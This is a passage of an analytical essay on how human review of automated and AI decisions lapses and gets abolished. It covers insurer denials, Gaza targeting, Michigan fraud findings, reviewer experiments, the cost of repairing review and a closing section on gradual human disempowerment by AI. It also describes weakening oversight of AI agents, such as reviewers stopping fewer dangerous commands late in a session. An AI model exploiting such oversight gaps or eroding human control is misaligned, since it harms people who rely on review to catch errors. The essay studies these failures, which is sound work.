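So far these are mostly plans. Monitoring without routine approval was still rare, and none of the interviewees said their organization let AI work with only limited supervision. One bank required a person to be involved in every AI system it used. An architect of defense surveillance systems said that national law, not technology, kept people responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change quickly in an active conflict. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that interviews at one point in time can't show whether organizations will follow the paths they describe.

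### Why we can't count the cases

The number of rows in the table is weak evidence that lapsed reviews usually persist, because it depends heavily on how each case became public. The reporting on Cigna, UnitedHealth and Gaza relied on insiders, and the Uber and debt-collection cases came out in court. Many similar reviews probably never reach a reporter or a judge. Some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, which patients can find hard to disprove, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

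Private companies can abolish a review even more quietly. A retailer that removes an override button doesn't have to tell anyone, and outsiders know about Amazon's program largely because former employees talked. Governments leave more of a record, in audits, hearings and documents released under freedom of information laws. This may be why three of the four cases of abolition without a known lapse involve public agencies.

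Lapsed reviews that organizations keep are also easier to find because they last longer. Suppose that every year ten organizations let a review lapse and abolish it a year later, while another ten let theirs lapse and keep it for ten years. Half of all lapses end in abolition within a year. But at any given time there are about 100 lapsed reviews at the organizations that keep them and only ten at those that soon abolish them, so an investigator who looked for lapsed reviews might wrongly conclude that abolition was rare.

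The interview study has a selection problem of its own. Bosch and colleagues point out that organizations with the most opaque practices may be the least likely to take part. They also heard little from compliance and legal staff, who might know best why a company keeps requiring a signature.

It can be hard to establish even whether judgment lapsed before the review was abolished. Once an agency has abolished a review, nobody can test how well the reviewers were doing it. Anthropic ran a planted-error test while the prompts were still the default, but it also wanted to replace them. A company whose reviewers caught 90% of planted errors might keep the review and publish nothing.

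### When a lapse should lead to abolition

The cases of Australia and the car lender show that judgment doesn't always lapse before the review is abolished. Showing that it usually does would require a sample of organizations chosen before anyone knew what would happen to their reviews, with the reviewers tested at the start, and no such sample exists.

The claim that a lapse in judgment leads to abolition is more plausible when the review still takes a lot of time or effort and no law or liability makes the signature worth keeping. Both conditions held for Claude Code, but neither held for Cigna's bulk denials.

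Changes in the law could test this explanation. Britain has made it easier for organizations to let software make decisions without a human reviewer, and the European Commission has proposed to do the same. If companies keep nominal reviewers mainly to satisfy the old rules, many will probably now drop them. If the reviewers stay, their employers must have another reason to keep them, perhaps to have someone to blame.

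## Whether the system's reliability matters

An organization whose reviewers have stopped checking can argue that its software is nearly always right, so careful reviewers would have found little to correct. This defense is plausible, but it assumes that the reviewers relaxed because the software was good, or that the organization waited for good software before letting them relax. There is less evidence for either assumption than one might expect. It is also unclear whether reliability should affect the decision to abolish a review that no longer catches anything.

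### How a better system can let through more errors

Suppose an office replaces software that is wrong 5% of the time with software that is wrong 2% of the time. The office's reviewers caught 80% of the old software's errors. They come to expect good recommendations from the new software and catch only 20% of its errors.

| Per 10,000 cases | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 200 |
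| Errors the reviewers catch | 400 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 100 (1%) | 160 (1.6%) |

The new software makes 60% fewer mistakes than the old, yet 60% more mistakes get past the reviewers. This happens only if the reviewers' catch rate falls a long way. If they still caught half of the new software's mistakes, the same number would get through with either system. And if the new software were wrong less than 1% of the time, fewer mistakes would get through with no review than with the old software and review.

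### Why an organization might prefer a worse AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to ask how good an AI an organization should want. The AI finds the organization's best option with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. An employee learns what the options are worth with probability e, which depends on how hard she works. If she has the final say, she chooses her own favorite when she is informed and accepts the AI's proposal when she isn't. If α is again the fraction of the best option's value that her favorite delivers, the organization can expect this share of the full value:

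eα + (1 − e)E

A better AI gives her less reason to work, because she loses less by being uninformed. In a simple version of the model, where she likes the AI's choice as much as her own, her effort is e = 1 − E. If α is 0.9, the organization gets:

| AI's chance of finding the best option (E) | Employee's chance of being informed (e) | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 90% |
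| 45% | 55% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 82% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In this example, the organization does worse with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time than with no AI. The AI is worth having only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time.

Athey and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on how much the AI affects the employee's effort and how closely her interests match the organization's. If the AI is nearly perfect, the organization should let it decide. If the AI hardly affects her effort, she can keep the final say and every improvement in the AI helps. If it affects her effort strongly, the organization may prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose proposals she dislikes so much that she would rather do the work herself. The organization may also give the final say to an AI that it deliberately leaves weaker than it could be, so that she keeps working on the cases the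 AI can't settle.

The example overstates people's ability by assuming that an employee without an AI always learns everything she needs. Her job is also easier than a reviewer's. When the AI in the basic model fails, it finds nothing, so she knows she has to do the work, whereas a wrong recommendation in an approval queue usually looks like a right one.

Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organizations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying for accurate results, the obvious way to do this, becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and raises her chance of catching an error from 20% to 80%. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, her check makes a correct result 3 percentage points more likely,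 so she needs a bonus of about $33 per correct result to make the effort worthwhile. At a 2% error rate she needs about $83, and at 0.1% she needs nearly $1,700. The paper proves that the cost grows without limit if pay depends only on observed accuracy.

This result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may limit its use of AI, accept the occasional failure or prefer a less reliable system. Planting errors might be cheaper. If one case in 50 contains a planted error and the reviewer is paid for catching it, she has a reason to check however good the software becomes.

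### What recruiters did with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua ran the best-known experiment on this question, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real math score. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy.

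He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was, and let them practice with it on eight applications and see the correct answers. The results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups come from his statistical estimates.

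| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s | 19 s |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The evidence is weak, because the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, the gap was larger but only borderline significant.

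The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI made people work more than they would have alone, while the better one didn't noticeably make them work less. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

These figures imply that recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones, while those with the 75% AI rejected about 95% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. The higher catch rate with the less accurate AI fits the theory, but 95% is hard to believe. Dell'Acqua had told these recruiters that the AI's mistakes were mostly close calls, and people without AI judged only 72% of all applicants correctly. The figure for how often these recruiters followed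 the AI may therefore not measure quite what it seems to.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, and the recruiters reduced that to 74% by overriding it. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions described the two systems differently in several ways, for example as making "a few" or "some" mistakes, so nobody can tell what the recruiters were reacting to.

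The recruiters didn't accept every recommendation, even from a nearly perfect system. Dell'Acqua told one group that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, but they went against it in about 15% of cases and were wrong every time. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also often overrode software that predicted better than most of them did.

### Reviewers who intervene and still miss the worst errors

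A reviewer who changes many recommendations can also fail to catch the ones that matter. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national math test. For each of 20 students, participants saw a short profile and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations that were nearly identical from both sources. They randomly assigned 108 participants to accept the recommendations unchanged, while the other 184 could change them.

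The participants who could make changes did so 63% of the time and made the predictions slightly worse. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept the recommendations. They were also less likely to adjust the worst recommendations (60% of those at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of the rest), and when they did, they moved them by less.

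The likely reason is that participants saw only the facts that the model had used, so they had no way to tell when a student had done far better than her profile suggested. By contrast, call workers in Allegheny County, who had their own access to family records, overrode the software more often when its score was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova didn't vary the quality of the recommendations, so their experiment can't show how greater reliability affects reviewers. But it suggests that a diligent reviewer without independent information may catch no more of the serious errors than an idle one.

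### Rare errors

Errors are rarer in a more reliable system, and people tend to miss rare things even when no machine is advising them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

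This loss of vigilance doesn't cancel out the benefit of having fewer errors. Missing 7% of targets that appear in half of all images means missing a target in 3.5% of images, while missing 30% of targets that appear in 1% of images means missing one in only 0.3%. Rarer errors would do more total harm only if people became far less attentive than these volunteers did.

Some of the misses may also come from pressing the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed few rare targets if they could correct their previous answer. An undo button in an approval queue might therefore let reviewers correct some errors they notice just after clicking.

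### People also accept wrong answers from unreliable systems

If reviewers relaxed only with systems that had proved reliable, they should stay alert with one that is wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult an AI chatbot but were free to ignore it. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give a wrong answer to about half of the questions.

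Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. They adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Participants without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with it got 71% right when it was set to be correct, but 32% when it was set to be wrong.

The chatbot didn't have a good record for these people to rely on. They may have trusted it because of their experience with other AI systems, or because it explained its answers confidently. They received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how often it was wrong. The people who consulted it may have been the ones who didn't know the answer and were less able to spot a mistake. But many reviewers are in the same position, and few organizations tell them how often the software is wrong.

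Well-written reasons can increase trust in a system without making it more accurate. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes an experiment by Harvard researchers in which 72 experts and 156 less specialized screeners evaluated 48 proposals for improving health around the world. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that written reasons made evaluators even more likely to defer, including when the AI was wrong, and that they passed up promising ideas as a result. Even so, both groups with AI did better overall than the group without it.

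Explanations can also help people catch errors, at least when they can check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the American law school entrance exam. Those who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation recovered from 47.5%. The group that saw explanations also agreed more often with the AI's correct answers. A reader can find the false step in a logical argument, but it is much harder to check a claim that an early-stage health project will probably fail.

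Reviewers can also become less careful while the system stays the same. Participants in a test of Claude Code's permission prompts stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, though the agent had not improved. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Reviewers' beliefs about a system and the time they have spent reviewing may affect them at least as much as the system's error rate.

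### How reliable the systems were when review lapsed

The cases don't suggest that organizations wait for software to reach any common standard of reliability before they let review lapse or abolish it. Several cases have no known error rate, and the figures that exist measure different things.

| Case | Known or alleged errors | Known test of the software | Who bore the cost of most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
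| Michigan fraud findings | 93% of the computer's own findings were wrong | None before launch | Benefit claimants |
| Targets in Gaza | About 10% of a sample, by officers' accounts | Hand-checked sample | People marked as targets, their families and bystanders |
| Cigna's bulk denials | Unknown | None made public | Patients |
| UnitedHealth's nursing-home reviews | Unknown; plaintiffs allege that over 90% of appeals succeed | None made public | Patients |
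| Australian aged care | Unknown; department changed 132 of the 224 results it clearly ruled on | No trial of the algorithm before launch | Older people |
| Amazon's purchasing | Unpublished; a former manager called it "a better model" | Comparison with the previous year's orders | Amazon |
| Car lender | 6.8% lower default rate than human underwriters | Randomized comparison | The lender |

Michigan abolished human review of fraud findings that were almost always wrong. The 93% error rate covers only people the computer accused, not the claimants it cleared, so it overstates how often the system was wrong overall. But a reviewer who checked only the accusations would still have found many errors. If the agency had made reliability a condition for removing reviewers, it would have needed to measure the system's reliability first, and there is no sign that it did.

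The army in Gaza came closer to waiting for evidence, since by the officers' accounts it checked a sample first. But it accepted an error rate of one name in ten on a list of people to kill. An online retailer would probably require better accuracy from software that orders its stock. The sample result may have influenced the army's decision less than the tens of thousands of names waiting for approval.

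### Volume, cost and who pays for mistakes

Volume is a rival explanation, but it doesn't explain everything. Cigna's doctors had 300,000 denials to sign in two months, and Amazon sold millions of products, but Utah's judges approved warrants about as quickly in a quiet rural district as in the busiest one. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a time limit. Volume may better explain why managers want faster reviews than why individual reviewers accept mistakes.

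The cost of review depends largely on volume, but whether review is worth paying for also depends on what an uncaught error costs the organization. Suppose a careful review costs $1 per case and catches 80% of errors. If each error costs the organization $5,000, the review pays for itself as long as the software is wrong more than once in 4,000 cases. If each error costs $10, the software has to be wrong more than once in eight cases. If errors cost the organization nothing, the review never pays for itself, however often the software is wrong.

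Reliability therefore matters financially to an organization only if the organization pays for the mistakes. Amazon lost money when it ordered the wrong amount, and the car lender lost money on bad loans. For both companies, there are known comparisons of the software's results with the staff's. Michigan's agency collected penalties from people it had falsely accused, so its errors brought in money, at least until the courts and the press began examining its cases. Cigna saved money on any wrong denial that a patient didn't appeal.

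People with little money or legal help are also less able to make an organization pay. HIIG's *AI under supervision* describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay large amounts. The article explains that people often can't challenge an automated decision in court because they can't see how the system reached it and so can't prove it was unlawful.

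The explanation based on power has exceptions too. The families reported to Allegheny County's hotline had little influence over it, yet its workers, who had good records and permission to disagree, kept checking the scores. The list of cases is also skewed toward this explanation, because an agency that ruins thousands of families makes the news, while a company that loses money on its own bad forecasts rarely does. To separate the effects of volume, cost and power, we would need to compare organizations with similar software and workloads but different liability for mistakes.

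### When nobody is catching anything

Once reviewers catch no errors, one can argue that the software's reliability no longer matters to the decision to abolish review. If the software is wrong in a fraction e of cases and reviewers catch a fraction h of those errors, review prevents errors in e·h of all cases, which is zero whenever h is zero. In 10,000 cases, software that is wrong 10% of the time produces 1,000 errors with or without the reviewer, and software that is wrong 1% of the time produces 100 either way. If the reviewer also never rejects a correct recommendation, abolishing her step saves her time in both cases without changing any results.

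A company that promises to keep a person in charge until its software is 99% accurate may therefore be offering very little. If its reviewer catches no errors, she protects no one while the software is only 90% accurate, and removing her at 99% adds no risk. The company's paperwork would change when the software reached the threshold, but people would already have lost the protection of human review.

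The argument holds only if h is almost exactly zero. If a reviewer catches 5% of errors, she stops 50 errors in 10,000 cases when the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only five when it is wrong 1% of the time. Few of the organizations in the earlier cases have measured their catch rate precisely enough to say it is zero. A reviewer who rejects many correct recommendations, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, may also make the results worse than the software's alone.

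Reliability still determines how many people the system harms. In the office whose software is wrong 10% of the time, abolishing a useless review prevents no errors, while cutting the error rate to 1% prevents 900 in every 10,000 decisions. Managers who argue about whether to keep the signature may neglect the more important question of whether the software is good enough to use.

### Reviving a reviewer

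Abolishing the review should also be compared with repairing it, not just with leaving it as it is. Shimabukuro (2026), a commentary written with the help of AI, reports results from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. The share of wrong AI answers that people overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still did far worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

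Reliability determines whether such a repair is worth the money. Suppose an office could raise its catch rate by the same amount for an extra $1 per case:

| Per 10,000 cases | Software wrong 10% of the time | Software wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 10 |
| Additional errors caught | 223 | About 2 |
| Extra cost per error caught | About $45 | About $4,500 |

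The first office should probably repair its review. The second might do better to spend the money elsewhere, unless its errors are very serious. So the decision to abolish a nominal review should depend on how reliable the system is, because an organization that abolishes the review loses the chance to revive it and catch the system's errors.

Changing the order of work may help as well. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in two simulated experiments, showing them the AI's opinion either before or after they made their own judgment. Wrong AI opinions affected people's judgments, particularly when shown first. An office could ask its reviewers to record their own answer before they see the recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for programmers, though this would use up much of the time the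 software was supposed to save.

Reviving human review requires somebody who still has the skill and authority to disagree with the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that human oversight doesn't maintain itself, and that rules should require reviewers to show that they can override the system. An organization that keeps a nominal reviewer can strengthen the position, but if it abolishes the position, it may have to rebuild it from nothing. Australian senators, for example, have needed a bill to try to restore an override that officials removed shortly before a system's launch. But a clerk who has approved everything for five years may not be much easier to retrain than a new one.

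### The cost of false assurance

An empty review can do harm of its own if it makes people trust a bad system. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could change the recommendations were more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't, although their predictions were slightly worse. Being able to make changes also led people to choose the algorithm over another person's advice more often, about 73% of the time instead of 66%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were about 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

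If a reviewer's signature reassures managers, regulators and the public, they may take longer to discover a fault. An office that decides 1,000 cases a month with software that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 mistakes a month. If the signature delays a repair by a year, the office makes 600 additional mistakes. The number grows with the error rate, so false assurance is most dangerous when the software is least reliable.

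Nobody has measured how long a nominal review delays repairs. Abolishing the review doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault quickly. Michigan's system, for example, ran for nearly two years with no person involved in many of its findings. Still, it is easier to prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it carelessly, so an openly automated system may be easier to challenge.

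A nominal reviewer can also be useful as a witness. The public learned about Cigna's ten-second batches and the 20-second checks in Gaza largely because people who had worked inside these systems described them. If software had done the signing, nobody could have said how little the signature meant. Abolishing the reviewer's role can therefore matter even if the reviewer catches no errors, because it removes a person who knows what is happening and might refuse to continue or tell someone.

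### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a similar concern about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of their future without a sudden AI takeover. In their view, economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they have depended on human work and cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs employees and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests. Voting, ownership and other formal controls might remain but have less and less effect.

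This would resemble de facto removal on a much larger scale, and it could happen even with reliable software. An AI could carry out every task exactly as an insurer or ministry wanted, and people could still lose influence if the institution no longer needed them. A lower error rate wouldn't help, because an error here means a departure from what the institution wants, which may differ from what the people affected want. Cigna's list could have worked as intended and still denied van Terheyden a blood test that an outside doctor found justified.

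Critics reply that people who own capital or vote could use capable AI systems to protect their interests, including by noticing when an institution was starting to neglect them. They also doubt that many small losses of influence would add up to a permanent one, since governments and voters can change course. Kulveit and colleagues think changing course would be hard, because the institutions that would have to do it would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

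The cases of human review offer only limited evidence on this disagreement. They show that a formal control can survive for years after it has stopped affecting results, and that organizations have little reason to fix this when other people suffer from the mistakes. But courts, regulators, journalists and legislators, who were outside the organizations and still using their own judgment, found several of the failures and forced changes, sometimes after long delays.
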